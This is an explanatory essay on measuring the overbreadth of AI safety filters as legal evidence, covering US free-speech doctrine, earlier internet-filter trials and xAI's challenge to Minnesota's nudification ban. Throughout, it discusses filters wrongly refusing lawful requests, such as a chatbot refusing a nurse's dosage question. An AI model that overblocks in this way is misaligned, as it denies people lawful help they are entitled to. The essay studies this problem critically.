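# Measuring the Overbreadth of AI Safety Filters as Evidence of Narrow Tailoring

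## What are safety filters, and what does narrow tailoring ask of them?

A safety filter is any mechanism that refuses, blocks, weakens or reroutes an AI system's answer to prevent harm. Developers train some filters into the model and build others around it. All of them make mistakes, and one common mistake is blocking an acceptable request. For example, a chatbot might refuse to tell a nurse what dose of a drug is lethal, when the nurse is asking in order to avoid giving that dose.

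Under United States free-speech law, narrow tailoring requires a government restriction on speech to fit its purpose. How closely it must fit depends on the kind of restriction. This requirement becomes relevant to AI safety filters when a government orders AI companies to filter, or makes filtering unavoidable. Each mistaken refusal is then speech lost because of a law, and a court may want to know how many such refusals there are and whether a better design would have prevented them.

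### The kinds of filter

In refusal training, a developer shows the model many requests paired with the desired responses, and adjusts the model until it declines harmful requests on its own. The tendency to refuse is spread through the whole model, so there is no separate part that an outsider could inspect or switch off.

A classifier is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that scores text for danger. An input classifier scores the user's request before the main model processes it. An output classifier scores the answer and cuts it off if the score crosses a threshold. The developer can change that threshold without retraining anything.

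Rerouting sends a flagged request to a weaker model that can handle ordinary questions but is too limited to help much with dangerous ones. The user still gets an answer, though it may be worse.

Blocking by place or age turns a feature off for everyone in a given state or country, or for everyone who has not proved they are an adult. Texas requires this type of age check on pornographic websites, and the Supreme Court (2025) upheld it in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*. The errors involve misclassifying people more than text, as when an adult without the right documents loses access to material that is lawful for adults.

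Account suspension takes effect after misuse and blocks all of a user's requests, including lawful ones. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, bans users for undressing real people with its image tool, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The memorandum also cites xAI's statement that it can selectively deactivate the image-editing feature.

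Developers use these mechanisms in layers. A request that gets past the input classifier can still trigger a trained refusal, so one layer's error rate may be a poor measure of what users experience.

### Two ways to be wrong

Any filter decision has one of four outcomes.

| | Filter stops it | Filter passes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawful request** | False positive | Correct pass |
| **Harmful request** | Correct block | Missed harm |

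The false-positive rate comes from the top row and is the number of false positives divided by all lawful requests, whether stopped or passed. The missed-harm rate comes from the bottom row and is the number of missed harms divided by all harmful requests. If a tester sends 2,000 lawful requests and the filter stops 40, the false-positive rate is 2 percent. If the tester then sends 50 harmful requests and 10 get through, the missed-harm rate is 20 percent. A third figure, the false discovery rate, comes from the left-hand column and is the share of blocked requests that are lawful. It depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are.

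For a given classifier, lowering the threshold catches more harm but also blocks more innocent requests. At the extremes, a filter that refuses everything misses no harm, and a filter that passes everything has a false-positive rate of zero, so neither error rate means much without the other. A better classifier can lower both rates at once, which matters for narrow tailoring because it means that some of the lost speech was avoidable.

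The table also depends on a reference standard, the rule by which a request counts as acceptable, and somebody has to choose it because a lawful request can still be harmful. A company will normally use its own policy, while a court would use the law on protected speech, meaning expression that the First Amendment shields unless the government can justify restricting it. These standards differ widely because few categories of speech are unprotected. The Supreme Court lists obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement and speech integral to criminal conduct. If a company forbids all sexual fiction and its filter stops a story that is explicit but not legally obscene, the company counts a correct block, even though it is a false positive by the constitutional standard. A company's published error rate may therefore be much lower than the rate a judge would care about.

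Weakened and rerouted answers are also hard to classify in the table. A tester who counts only outright refusals will report a lower false-positive rate than one who also counts evasive replies to requests that should have received a full answer.

### What a government has to prove

American courts first classify a law that restricts speech, and its class determines the level of scrutiny. Courts presume that a content-based law, which targets speech for what it communicates, is unconstitutional. It survives only if it passes strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it. A content-neutral law, such as a limit on noise, faces intermediate scrutiny. The government must have an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A law that reaches only unprotected speech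 gets rational-basis review, which any conceivable reasonable ground satisfies.

A statute requiring AI companies to block answers on a named subject looks content-based, because someone must read an answer to tell whether the statute covers it. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, expects courts to apply strict scrutiny to laws such as those aimed at chatbot messages about self-harm, and intermediate scrutiny to rules on privacy, disclosure or content-neutral age checks.

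*Paxton* complicates that forecast. The Texas law plainly singled out sexual content, yet the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny. It reasoned that children have no right to see material that is obscene for them, that checking age is an ordinary way to enforce that limit, and that the burden on adults was therefore incidental. A state defending a filter requirement could similarly argue that the law targets unprotected output and that the lawful requests filters block are a side effect. That argument is vulnerable because the majority stressed that adults could still reach everything once they had proved their age. A user whose request is refused has no way to prove eligibility and no other route to the output. The majority also conceded that, for fully protected speech, a ban and a lesser burden receive the same level of scrutiny.

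Under strict scrutiny, the government carries the burden throughout. Under the procedure the Supreme Court described in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the court assumes that some protected speech may be regulated, then looks for the least restrictive way to reach the goal. Once the challengers propose plausible alternatives, the government must prove that these would be less effective than the law it chose. An alternative that burdens less speech defeats the statute only if it is at least as effective at preventing harm.

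The justices disagree about how hard strict scrutiny is to satisfy. The majority in *Paxton* counted only one free-speech case in which a law had survived it, and that law banned material support for foreign terrorist groups. Justice Kagan, dissenting, called the test highly rigorous but not fatal, and thought the Texas law might well have survived it.

The government has to use the least restrictive means only under strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court settled this for content-neutral rules on the time, place or manner of speech in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989). New York City required performers at a park bandshell to use the city's sound equipment and technician. An appeals court struck the rule down because the city could have controlled the volume in less intrusive ways. The Supreme Court reversed, and faulted the appeals court for sifting through "all the available or imagined alternative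 means". It was enough that the city would have served its interest less effectively without the rule.

*Ward* did set an outer limit, which is the closest the case law comes to a rule about false positives. A government may not regulate in a way that "a substantial portion of the burden on speech" fails to advance its goals. The opinion contrasts the sound rule, which addressed excessive and inadequate amplification without otherwise restricting the concerts, with a ban on all handbills, which would suppress a great deal of speech that causes neither fraud nor litter. A filter that blocks instructions for making a nerve agent resembles the sound rule, while one that blocks most questions about organic chemistry is closer to the handbill ban.

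The Supreme Court also held in *Ward* that a rule's validity depends on its relation to the overall problem, not on how far it helps in one case. The performers had objected that the city's interest in adequate sound had nothing to do with them, because their own concerts had never lacked volume. The Court called this beside the point. On this reasoning, rates of wrongful refusal are better evidence about filters than anecdotes are, and a striking wrongful refusal proves little until somebody shows how often such refusals happen.

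In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the same approach to a law requiring TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the platform or have it shut out of the United States. TikTok and its users proposed milder measures, such as disclosure requirements and limits on data sharing. The Court said these did not change the analysis because the government has latitude in choosing how to pursue a content-neutral interest. It also gave weight to Congress's predictions about what China might do with users' data, even without proof that China had already done it.

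The government still has a burden of proof under intermediate scrutiny. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court reviewed a Massachusetts law that kept people out of buffer zones around abortion clinics. The record showed trouble mainly at one Boston clinic on Saturday mornings. The state had to demonstrate that measures burdening substantially less speech would fail, "not simply that the chosen route is easier". Lyons writes that intermediate scrutiny requires the plaintiff to show a significant government interest and narrow tailoring, but *McCullen* puts the burden on the government for at least the tailoring.

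*McCullen* and *TikTok* seem to conflict, but the *TikTok* opinion offers a way to reconcile them. In *McCullen*, Massachusetts had not considered measures that other jurisdictions had already used successfully, whereas in *TikTok* the Supreme Court said Congress had not ignored any approach "already proven effective". Untested alternatives thus count for little under intermediate scrutiny, while proven ones may count for a good deal. A filter that exists only in a research paper would therefore carry little weight, but a rival company's filter that stops as much harm in daily use, with far fewer false positives, would carry more.

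The level of scrutiny also affects which side loses when the data are disputed. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), a strict-scrutiny case about violent video games, the justices refused to defer to a legislature's view of competing psychological studies. Under intermediate scrutiny, a legislature need only draw reasonable inferences from substantial evidence. If two measurements of the same filter conflict, a law could therefore fail strict scrutiny but survive intermediate scrutiny. Neither test sets a numerical threshold, so no false-positive rate is automatically unconstitutional.

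### Two meanings of overbreadth

An engineer calls a filter overbroad when it blocks too many requests that it should have allowed, so the unit to count is the request. In constitutional law, the word describes a statute, and the unit is an application of the statute. Under the doctrine of substantial overbreadth, a court strikes down the whole law, even for people it could validly restrict, if its unconstitutional applications are substantial relative to its legitimate ones.

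A lawsuit against a law as a whole is a facial challenge, and the challenger bears the burden of proving it. The Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws on how large internet platforms moderate content. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not done the analysis that a facial challenge requires. A court must first establish everything the law covers, then decide which applications violate the First Amendment, and finally "measure them against the rest", as the Supreme Court put it. For content moderation, this means examining every covered platform or function. In an as-applied challenge, by contrast, a company contests only what the law does to it. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes that the line between the two is not always clear, because a challenger who seeks relief beyond its own circumstances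 must meet the facial standard for that broader relief.

In *Paxton*, the justices took the counting literally. The parties disagreed about whether the Texas law required a website to check ages for all of its content or only for the sexual part. The Supreme Court did not resolve this. Even if the law reached all content and that were unconstitutional, the facial challenge failed because the challengers had not tried to show that websites willing to separate their content substantially outnumbered those that were unwilling.

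A filter's false-positive rate cannot simply replace the comparison that overbreadth doctrine makes between a law's unconstitutional applications and its legitimate ones. The rate divides wrongful blocks by all lawful requests, most of which the law never affects. If each block counts as an application of the law, the ratio of false positives to correct blocks is a closer measure, and it can be alarmingly high even when the false-positive rate is tiny.

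The other reason is that a wrongful block is not necessarily an application of the law. If a statute requires companies to stop only unprotected output, and a company complies with a crude keyword list that blocks thousands of lawful requests, the state will say that the company chose the list and the statute did not require it. An engineer can measure the list's errors without considering the alternatives or the penalties, but the challenger has to show that any workable filter would have made many of the same errors, or that the penalties made a more precise filter too risky for any sensible company.

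### How a company's errors become a constitutional matter

All of these tests apply to governments. The Free Speech Clause limits the government's power to burden private people's speech or their access to speech, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*. A company that voluntarily filters its own product is a private party, so its filter is not a government restriction. A user whose harmless question is refused by such a filter has no First Amendment claim against the company, whatever the filter's false-positive rate.

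The company may itself have a constitutional right to filter. In *Moody*, the justices treated selecting and presenting content as speech activity. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, extends this to AI, arguing that choosing training data and shaping guardrails are editorial decisions like a newspaper's. This is an advocate's position, and it remains disputed whether AI output is protected speech at all. Minnesota's attorney general argues that xAI merely supplies a tool and does not speak. Both sides can still agree that a voluntary refusal is not state action.

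The errors of private filters can still reach a court by four routes, and each calls for different evidence.

The clearest case is a legal mandate. Since August 1, 2026, Minnesota has prohibited companies from offering tools that produce realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original picture did not show them. A company that wants to keep its image editor available there has to block some outputs, and any lawful images it blocks as a result are part of the law's burden. The useful measurement is the error that remains when a company takes reasonable care to comply, because a state can deny responsibility for errors caused by a company's carelessness.

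Liability can have the same effect without mentioning filters. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the justices struck down a Los Angeles ordinance under which a bookseller had been convicted of possessing an obscene book. The book itself had no protection, but the justices reasoned that a seller answerable for every book on the shelves would stock only a few, so the seller's burden "would become the public's burden". Barthold applies this reasoning to AI developers, arguing that a company that fears damages over some answers will refuse many others. *Ashcroft* adds that speakers may censor themselves to avoid a trial when the law offers only an affirmative defence, which requires the accused to face the charge first and then prove compliance.

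Courts have done little to test the theory on AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide, alleging among other things that the product lacked safeguards suited to his age. Lyons considers the suit a content-based restriction in substance, because the alleged harm came entirely from the chatbot's words. The trial court declined to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds and the case later settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question. Anyone making the *Smith* argument about filters would also need evidence that refusals changed after the threat of liability arose, because the law did not cause a developer to refuse requests it was already refusing.

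On the third route, challengers offer the filter as a less restrictive alternative to a ban. The statute in *Ashcroft* threatened commercial websites with a $50,000 fine and six months in prison for posting material harmful to minors. Its challengers argued that parents could install filtering software instead. The Supreme Court kept the law on hold pending trial because the government had not shown that filters would work less well. In such a case, the challenger defends the filter's accuracy and the government attacks it. This argument depends on strict scrutiny, however. The challengers in *Paxton* also proposed filtering software, but the majority held that the proposal would not matter even if the software were equally or more effective.

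An AI developer facing a ban on a model or feature could likewise offer its own filter as a less restrictive alternative, but the comparison with *Ashcroft* is imperfect. The justices favored filters in that case because they acted at the receiving end. An adult could switch the software off, and a household without children never needed it. Most AI safety filters act at the source for every user, and users can't turn them off. Their false positives therefore affect adults who can't avoid them, which weakens the argument that filtering is the less restrictive measure.

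Officials can also pressure a company without passing a law. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a regulator may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing views on the government's behalf. Officials may still try to persuade companies, and it is difficult to prove that pressure caused a particular block. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided the same year, people whose posts social media companies had removed lost because they could not adequately trace the removals to federal officials; the platforms had their own reasons to moderate. A challenger would face the same problem with an AI filter. A sharp rise in refusals on one topic, days after an official demanded it, would be useful evidence, but only if someone had been measuring those refusals beforehand and could rule out a change the company had already planned.

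## How did courts weigh the error rates of earlier internet filters?

American courts have held trials about how often pornography filters block the wrong web pages. The experts in those trials counted pages, while a study of AI would count requests, but they too had to choose a sample and define a mistake before reporting an error rate. The judges' reactions to those choices are the closest thing to precedent for measuring AI safety filters.

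### The library-filter trial

The Children's Internet Protection Act required public libraries that took either of two federal subsidies to certify that their filters blocked images that were obscene or child pornography for all patrons, and images harmful to minors for minors. Libraries, patrons and web publishers sued. Three federal judges heard eight days of testimony, mostly about what filtering software could do, and Becker (2002) wrote their opinion in *American Library Association v. United States*.

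The government offered three studies of error rates and the plaintiffs offered one. Two of the four used lists of sites that the researcher had compiled. Chris Lemmons, testifying for the government, typed sexual phrases into Google and followed links until he had 197 sites that a filter should block. He then searched for terms such as "safe sex" and "anal cancer" to find sites that a filter might block by mistake. Chris Hunter, a graduate student testifying for the plaintiffs, tested 200 sites, half of them from hand-picked sources such as political groups, gambling sites and organizations that had opposed earlier internet laws. The judges gave both studies little weight because the lists weren't random and didn't necessarily resemble what library patrons look at.

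The other two studies started from library logs of the sites patrons had visited. The judges thought a truly random sample of the web would have been more accurate, if one were possible, but the researchers could not slant the selection because patrons had chosen the sites.

Cory Finnell, a consultant for the government, studied the filters at three libraries. He and three helpers tried to visit every blocked site and compared each one with the filter company's own definition of the blocked category.

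| Library and filter | Period in 2001 | Wrongly blocked sites | Share of blocked sites | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacoma, Cyber Patrol | August | 53 of 836 | 6.34% | 4.69–7.99% |
| Westerville, Websense | October 1–3 | 27 of 185 | 14.59% | 9.51–19.68% |
| Greenville, N2H2 | August 2–15 | 87 of 1,607 | 5.41% | 4.33–6.55% |

(Becker gives 1,674 as the number of Greenville sites, but the accurate and inaccurate blocks add up to 1,607, and only that total yields 5.41 percent.)

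David Biek, the head librarian at Tacoma's main library, drew a random sample of 786 from the 3,733 blocks that occurred there in October 2000. He found that 2 percent were mistakes under Cyber Patrol's definitions, but 4 percent were mistakes under the library's own policy, which prohibited only graphic pornographic pictures.

All of these figures are false discovery rates, so they don't show how often the filters turned away a patron with a lawful request. Greenville's system logged more than 500,000 records a day, so 87 wrongly blocked sites in two weeks suggest a false-positive rate far below 1 percent. A lawyer defending the filter would prefer that rate to the 5.41 percent, which helps the challenger.

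The judges rejected Finnell's denominator for missed pornography. He had sampled 254 sites that Greenville's filter let through, found three that it should have blocked, and reported a rate of 1.2 percent. The judges said he should have divided by all the sites that belonged in the blocked category. They gave the example of a filter that misses two of ten pornographic sites in a set of 1,010. Its miss rate is 20 percent by the standard method but only 0.2 percent by Finnell's, because his denominator includes the many innocent sites that the filter lets through. For wrongful blocks, however, the judges kept his denominator.

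The judges also criticized Finnell for not saving copies of the blocked pages. At trial the plaintiffs showed him screenshots of sites that he had counted as correct blocks, and he admitted that they contained only benign material. He thought the sites must have changed since his review, but without copies nobody could check. Biek had kept neither copies nor raw data, so the judges could not verify or refute his results.

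Patrons also knew about the filters and may have avoided borderline sites. Finnell had counted repeated attempts to reach a site as one block, which reduced 2,812 blocked requests in Tacoma to 895 sites. The judges wrote that this understated how many times patrons were wrongly refused. That is true, but counting every attempt could have raised or lowered the error rate, depending on which sites patrons tried repeatedly.

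The most important objection was that Finnell's study measured errors against the filters' own blocking categories instead of the statute. Those categories included full nudity and sexually explicit material in general, while the statute covered, for adults, only images that were obscene or child pornography. The study therefore counted a blocked nude photograph as correct even if the photograph was lawful. For this reason, the judges treated his range of error rates, which they rounded to between 6 and 15 percent, as a minimum. A developer that measures its AI filter against its own usage policy should expect courts to treat its error rate the same way.

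The plaintiffs' strongest evidence was a count of blocked sites, not an error rate. Benjamin Edelman, a Harvard student, ran more than 500,000 web addresses through four leading filters. He took them from parts of the Yahoo directory that had nothing to do with sex, such as its government section, and added similar sites. He found 6,777 that at least one filter blocked, including sites for a Honduran orphanage, aspiring dentists and a campaign for federalism in Uganda. Edelman also saved copies of the blocked pages, in some cases up to 48 hours after the block.

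After Edelman published his list of blocked pages, an employee of the company that made Cyber Patrol visited it. When Edelman repeated the test some months later, Cyber Patrol still blocked only 7 percent of the listed pages it had blocked before. N2H2 still blocked 55 percent of its pages, and Websense 76 percent. The judges inferred that Cyber Patrol's maker had accepted that its blocks were mistakes. They then applied the 93 percent correction rate to the entire list, which seems to be an error, since the list also covered pages blocked by the other three filters. The inference is still sensible, and it would work for AI. If a developer fixes a set of refusals soon after someone publishes them, that is good evidence that the developer considers them wrong.

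Joseph Janes of the University of Washington estimated how many of Edelman's pages had been wrongly blocked by having 16 reviewers with library experience judge a random sample. They asked whether a librarian would refer a patron to each site. Of 699 sites, they approved 474, or 68 percent, rejected 165 and could not find 60. The government objected that the voting rules favored approval, because two favorable votes settled the matter, while a single unfavorable vote sent the site to another round, where it could still be approved. It also objected that the result applied only to Edelman's list. The judges accepted both points and discounted the figures, but still found at least a few thousand wrongful blocks. They gave less weight to two other experts, who had reviewed 204 sites picked by the plaintiffs' lawyers. Those reviews confirmed that the filters had blocked some useful sites but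 were little help in estimating the total.

The judges applied strict scrutiny, so the government had to show that some filter could block enough pornography to satisfy the statute without blocking a substantial amount of protected speech, and it could not. The judges never said what error rate would have been acceptable. They wrote that the imprecision was "fatal under the First Amendment" even if mistakes made up only a small percentage of blocked sites. They relied more on the absolute number of wrongly blocked pages, which was at least tens of thousands for each filter, and on expert testimony that no available technology could avoid such errors.

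That testimony may not apply to AI filters. In 2002, the systems that collected pages for the filters could search only text, even though the statute concerned images. Filter companies also could not keep up with the 1.5 million new pages that appeared each day. A challenger today would need new evidence that current classifiers have similar limits.

The government also failed to show that less restrictive alternatives to filters would be ineffective. Libraries could post rules, check their logs, install privacy screens or tap an offending patron on the shoulder. Government witnesses said that filters had reduced the viewing of sexually explicit material, but they offered only anecdotes. The government had no data comparing how often patrons reached illegal images in libraries with and without filters.

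### Unblocking on request, and the 2003 reversal

The statute allowed librarians to disable a filter for research or other lawful purposes. The trial judges thought this did not solve the problem because patrons would be too embarrassed to ask. One plaintiff testified that as a young teenager she would not have asked a librarian to unblock pages on gay and lesbian issues. Tacoma accepted anonymous requests by email, but staff sometimes took several days to review them, and many libraries limited patrons to an hour or less online per day.

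The Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003). Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote for a plurality of four justices, who compared filtering with a library's ordinary decisions about which books to buy and therefore declined to apply strict scrutiny. The plurality did not reject the findings about errors, and it quoted the finding that many blocked pages were completely innocuous. It reasoned that even if such errors raised a constitutional difficulty, adults could easily overcome it by asking a librarian to unblock the page or switch off the filter.

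Justices Kennedy and Breyer cast the deciding votes but joined only the result, not the plurality's reasoning, according to FindLaw's commentary *A recent Supreme Court decision allowing the government to force public libraries*. Kennedy would have allowed a challenge to the law as applied at any library that could not or would not unblock lawful material for an adult without significant delay. The decision thus supports filters with a quick override much more than filters in general.

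Under the justices' reasoning, the lasting burden is the wrongful blocks that remain after a user asks for a review, plus the wait. A conventional error rate instead counts blocks when they occur, and the library studies measured neither the remaining blocks nor the wait. The trial judges knew only that patrons made few unblocking requests relative to the number of wrongly blocked sites. They took this as a sign that patrons were reluctant to ask, but it could also mean that few patrons had wanted those sites.

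A state defending an AI filter mandate could cite the 2003 decision if users could quickly get a wrongful refusal reversed. Without that, the comparison is weak, and it is weaker still because Congress was setting conditions on funding for public libraries, whereas a mandate would regulate private companies.

### Pennsylvania's blocking orders

A Pennsylvania law required internet providers to block child pornography that the state's attorney general identified. Providers often complied by blocking a site's numerical internet address, but hundreds or thousands of unrelated sites may share one address. *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (DuBois, 2004) struck down the law.

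The state had targeted fewer than 400 sites. The ACLU, one of the groups that brought the case, says in *Federal Court Strikes Down Pennsylvania Law That Blocked More Than One Million* that the blocks also cut off more than one million lawful sites with no sexual content. That is at least 2,500 lawful sites for every targeted one. The ACLU also says the judge found the law ineffective at blocking child pornography, which remained available online.

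Nearly everything the state's orders blocked was innocent. The state could still have truthfully reported a low false-positive rate, because a million sites might be a small part of the web.

Pennsylvania also argued that the providers were to blame, because the statute had not told them to use such crude methods. The judge did not accept this, because more precise blocking, by individual page address, was not practical for most providers at the time. An AI company that challenges a filter mandate could answer the same argument with similar evidence.

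### Filters as the less restrictive alternative

The challengers in the library and Pennsylvania cases attacked the blocking technology, but challengers in other cases have defended it as a less restrictive alternative to the law they wanted to defeat.

*United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000) concerned a federal law that in practice confined sexually explicit cable channels to the hours between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Congress worried about signal bleed, in which pictures or sound from a scrambled channel reach homes that have not subscribed. The proposed alternative was for cable companies to block a channel completely for any household that asked. Some children would still see or hear the channel because their parents would not ask, but children would also encounter signal bleed under the time limits. In a passage Becker quotes, the Supreme Court said the record was "silent as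 to the comparative effectiveness of the two alternatives". The government lost because it had the burden of proof.

*Playboy* thus requires a comparison between two imperfect measures, and proof that a voluntary filter sometimes fails is not enough.

The Supreme Court called *Playboy* the closest precedent when it decided *Ashcroft* in 2004. The majority acknowledged that filters blocked some harmless pages and missed some harmful ones, but thought they might protect children better than the Child Online Protection Act, which imposed criminal penalties on websites. A filter on a home computer could stop foreign pornography, which the statute did not reach, and could cover email as well as the web. Minors with their own credit cards could get around the age checks that the statute encouraged.

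The majority admitted a serious gap in the evidence about how well filters worked, which counted against the government because it had the burden of proof. The trial court had also made its findings five years earlier. The majority considered outdated facts a serious flaw in any case about the internet, and it sent the case back for a trial on current technology. AI developers often replace their models and filters within months, so a measurement of a filter's error rate could easily be out of date before trial.

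### What the 2006 trial found

Reed presided over that trial and permanently blocked the statute in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Gonzales* (2007). Relying on the plaintiffs' expert, he found that filters generally stopped about 95 percent of sexually explicit material. The government's experts, Mewett and Stark, had run their own tests on three sets of pages. The last column below shows the largest share of explicit pages that a law confined to American websites could have reached, based on Stark's separate estimates of where such pages were hosted.

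| Source of pages | Explicit pages blocked, AOL filter | Other pages blocked, AOL filter | Explicit pages blocked, other filters | Other pages blocked, other filters | Explicit pages on US sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results of popular searches | 98.7% | 19.6% | 87.4–98.6% | 2.9–32.8% | 87.4% |
| Results of randomly sampled searches | 93.8% | 12.5% | 56.6–90% | 0–20.7% | 88.4% |
| Random pages from search indexes | 91.1–91.4% | 22.3–23.6% | 39.8–87.6% | 0.4–21.9% | 44.2–55.6% |

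The AOL filter blocked the most pornography in all three tests, but it also blocked between an eighth and a quarter of the non-pornographic pages. Those shares are false-positive rates. Reed also cited Finnell's library study, which reported false discovery rates (the share of blocked pages that were wrongly blocked), without noting the difference. His confidence intervals for that study match Becker's only for Tacoma, so a lawyer who wants to use Finnell's figures should check the study itself.

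Reed struck down the statute despite evidence of high overblocking rates. He considered Mewett's figures unreliable because some filters could not be set to screen only for sexual content. AOL's "mature teen" setting, for instance, also blocked violent content, and Mewett counted some of those blocks as errors even though the filter was working as designed.

The judges in the library case had taken almost the opposite view, refusing to treat a block as correct merely because it matched the filter company's categories. The difference is easier to defend because the filters played different roles. The library statute imposed filters on adults, so the judges had reason to measure errors against the law's own limits. In *Gonzales*, parents would choose the software and its settings, and could permit a wrongly blocked site or turn the filter off for themselves. Reed therefore considered missed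 pornography the more important error. Most AI safety filters are closer to the library kind, since users cannot adjust them.

Reed should have compared the filters and the statute using the same population of pages. He had plenty of data on the filters but no measurement of how well the statute would work, because courts had never allowed it to take effect. He reasoned that the statute could not reach foreign websites, which he put at about half of all sexually explicit sites, based largely on random pages from search indexes. He dismissed the evidence from search results, where only about 12 percent of explicit pages were foreign. Yet when he praised the filters, he emphasized their performance on the most popular material and cited a figure of nearly 99 percent from popular searches.

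His conclusion mostly holds after the correction. Among the results of popular searches, a perfectly enforced statute could have reached at most 87.4 percent of explicit pages, the same share that the worst filter blocked. Real enforcement would have reached far fewer. Prosecutors had brought fewer than 20 stand-alone obscenity cases from 2000 to 2005, and the Justice Department had warned Congress that the new law could divert resources from more serious crimes. The comparison is closer for randomly sampled searches, where the weakest filters blocked only 56.6 percent of explicit pages, and the government might have used its own data to argue more strongly on this point.

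### What *Paxton* changed

*Playboy*, *Ashcroft* and *Gonzales* all depended on strict scrutiny. Under the intermediate scrutiny applied in *Paxton*, the challengers could have lost even if they had presented Reed's entire table. But the *Paxton* majority distinguished *Ashcroft* without overruling it, so the older approach still governs laws that receive strict scrutiny.

How far *Paxton* extends is unsettled, and the first lower-court rulings applied different levels of scrutiny. In November 2025 a federal appeals court allowed Florida to enforce limits on children's social media accounts. It applied intermediate scrutiny mainly because it considered the law content-neutral, so the ruling is weak support for extending *Paxton* to laws that target content. A month later, a federal trial judge in Texas applied strict scrutiny to a law requiring app stores to check every customer's age, and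 blocked it. Most of what apps offer is lawful for children, whereas much of the material on the websites in *Paxton* was material the state could keep from minors.

A law that made AI companies block a whole subject for everyone would differ even more from the law in *Paxton*, since adults could not reach the blocked answers by proving their age. If a court applied intermediate scrutiny anyway, evidence of the law's own errors would remain useful, though comparisons with a hypothetical filter would lose most of their value. A ratio like Pennsylvania's, with thousands of lawful sites blocked for each unlawful one, would still suggest that a law burdens substantially more speech than necessary.

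## What evidence is in dispute in xAI's case against Minnesota?

xAI is challenging Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" in federal court, in a case called *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The filings are full of numbers: suspended accounts, reports of child abuse material, and estimates of how many sexualized images Grok has produced. Neither side has counted the lawful images that the ban stops, although both narrow tailoring and overbreadth depend on that number.

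### What the ban covers

The statute, House File 1606, applies to anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software that lets users nudify a picture. An edited or generated image counts as nudified if it shows an intimate part that the original picture of an identifiable person did not show, and if it is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to that person.

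The ban takes its definition of an intimate part from Minnesota's law on sexual crimes, which lists the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. An image can therefore violate the ban without showing what most people would call nudity. xAI objects to this breadth, and the Minnesota Attorney General defends it. The state says the ban does not cover a photograph of a competitive swimmer in a Speedo but does cover an AI edit that puts a fully clothed person in one.

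The ban exempts images to which a human creator applies substantial technical or artistic skill, but it has no exception for consent, journalism, medicine or art. The state answers that people can make such images in other ways, and that an adult who wants a nude picture can pose for one. It relies on *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), in which a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to a law against tools that break the copy protection on DVDs. The court thought a teacher who wanted to show a clip could use a DVD player with a fast-forward button. The analogy fails for some users, such as a patient who uploads a clothed photo to see how her chest might look after surgery, because she cannot photograph the result in advance.

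The state gives two answers about satire that are hard to reconcile. xAI's example is an edit that turns a male politician into a shirtless strongman. The state first replies that anyone may make that picture without an automatic tool, for instance in Photoshop, which implies that Grok may not make it. It then says the ban exempts all parody and satire, because nobody could reasonably take them as fact. But a viewer can recognize the picture as satire and still believe that it shows the politician's real chest.

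The state also suggests that the federal court ask the Minnesota Supreme Court what "intimate part" means if existing state law leaves this unclear. Until a court settles the meaning, two careful testers could label the same picture differently, so any count of the images the ban covers would be provisional.

A company can owe up to $500,000 for each violation, and victims can sue for damages. xAI says in its complaint that liability is strict, meaning it depends only on whether a user created a covered image, not on what the company knew or intended.

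### From the July complaint to the October injunction

Legislators passed the bill by a combined vote of 197 to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). The governor signed it on May 7, 2026. xAI sued on July 27 and asked for an emergency order on July 29, three days before the law took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused on July 31 in a two-page *Order* (Frank, 2026). He took the company's wait of nearly three months as a sign that the harm was not immediate.

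The US Justice Department entered the case on August 18. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the department took no side on whether to suspend the law. The department argued that the law reaches further than federal law and warned that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry.

On September 4, Frank refused a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped Minnesota from enforcing the ban during the lawsuit. He again cited the delay, found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, and wrote that the balance of harms tipped "steeply" in the state's favor. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's case page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. But MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported that he called the constitutional issues complex. Days later,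 he refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal.

xAI appealed to the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota. On October 2 the court granted xAI an injunction that put the law on hold. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which relayed a CBS report.

Courts normally consider a challenger's chance of winning before they grant such an injunction, so the order is a mildly good sign for xAI. It doesn't show how the judges view the evidence, because they may have disagreed with Frank only about the delay or the harm. The appeal was still pending on November 4, when *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) said the appeal might settle what state of mind an AI company must have for a state to hold it liable.

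xAI might have had a stronger case for emergency relief with better measurements. It described its losses as money and users, and the state replied that they were small because xAI could adjust its tool. A count of lawful edits refused in Minnesota would have been better evidence of irreparable harm, since a later payment cannot restore lost speech. The state would then have objected that the speech belonged to the users and not to xAI.

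### Whose speech is an AI image?

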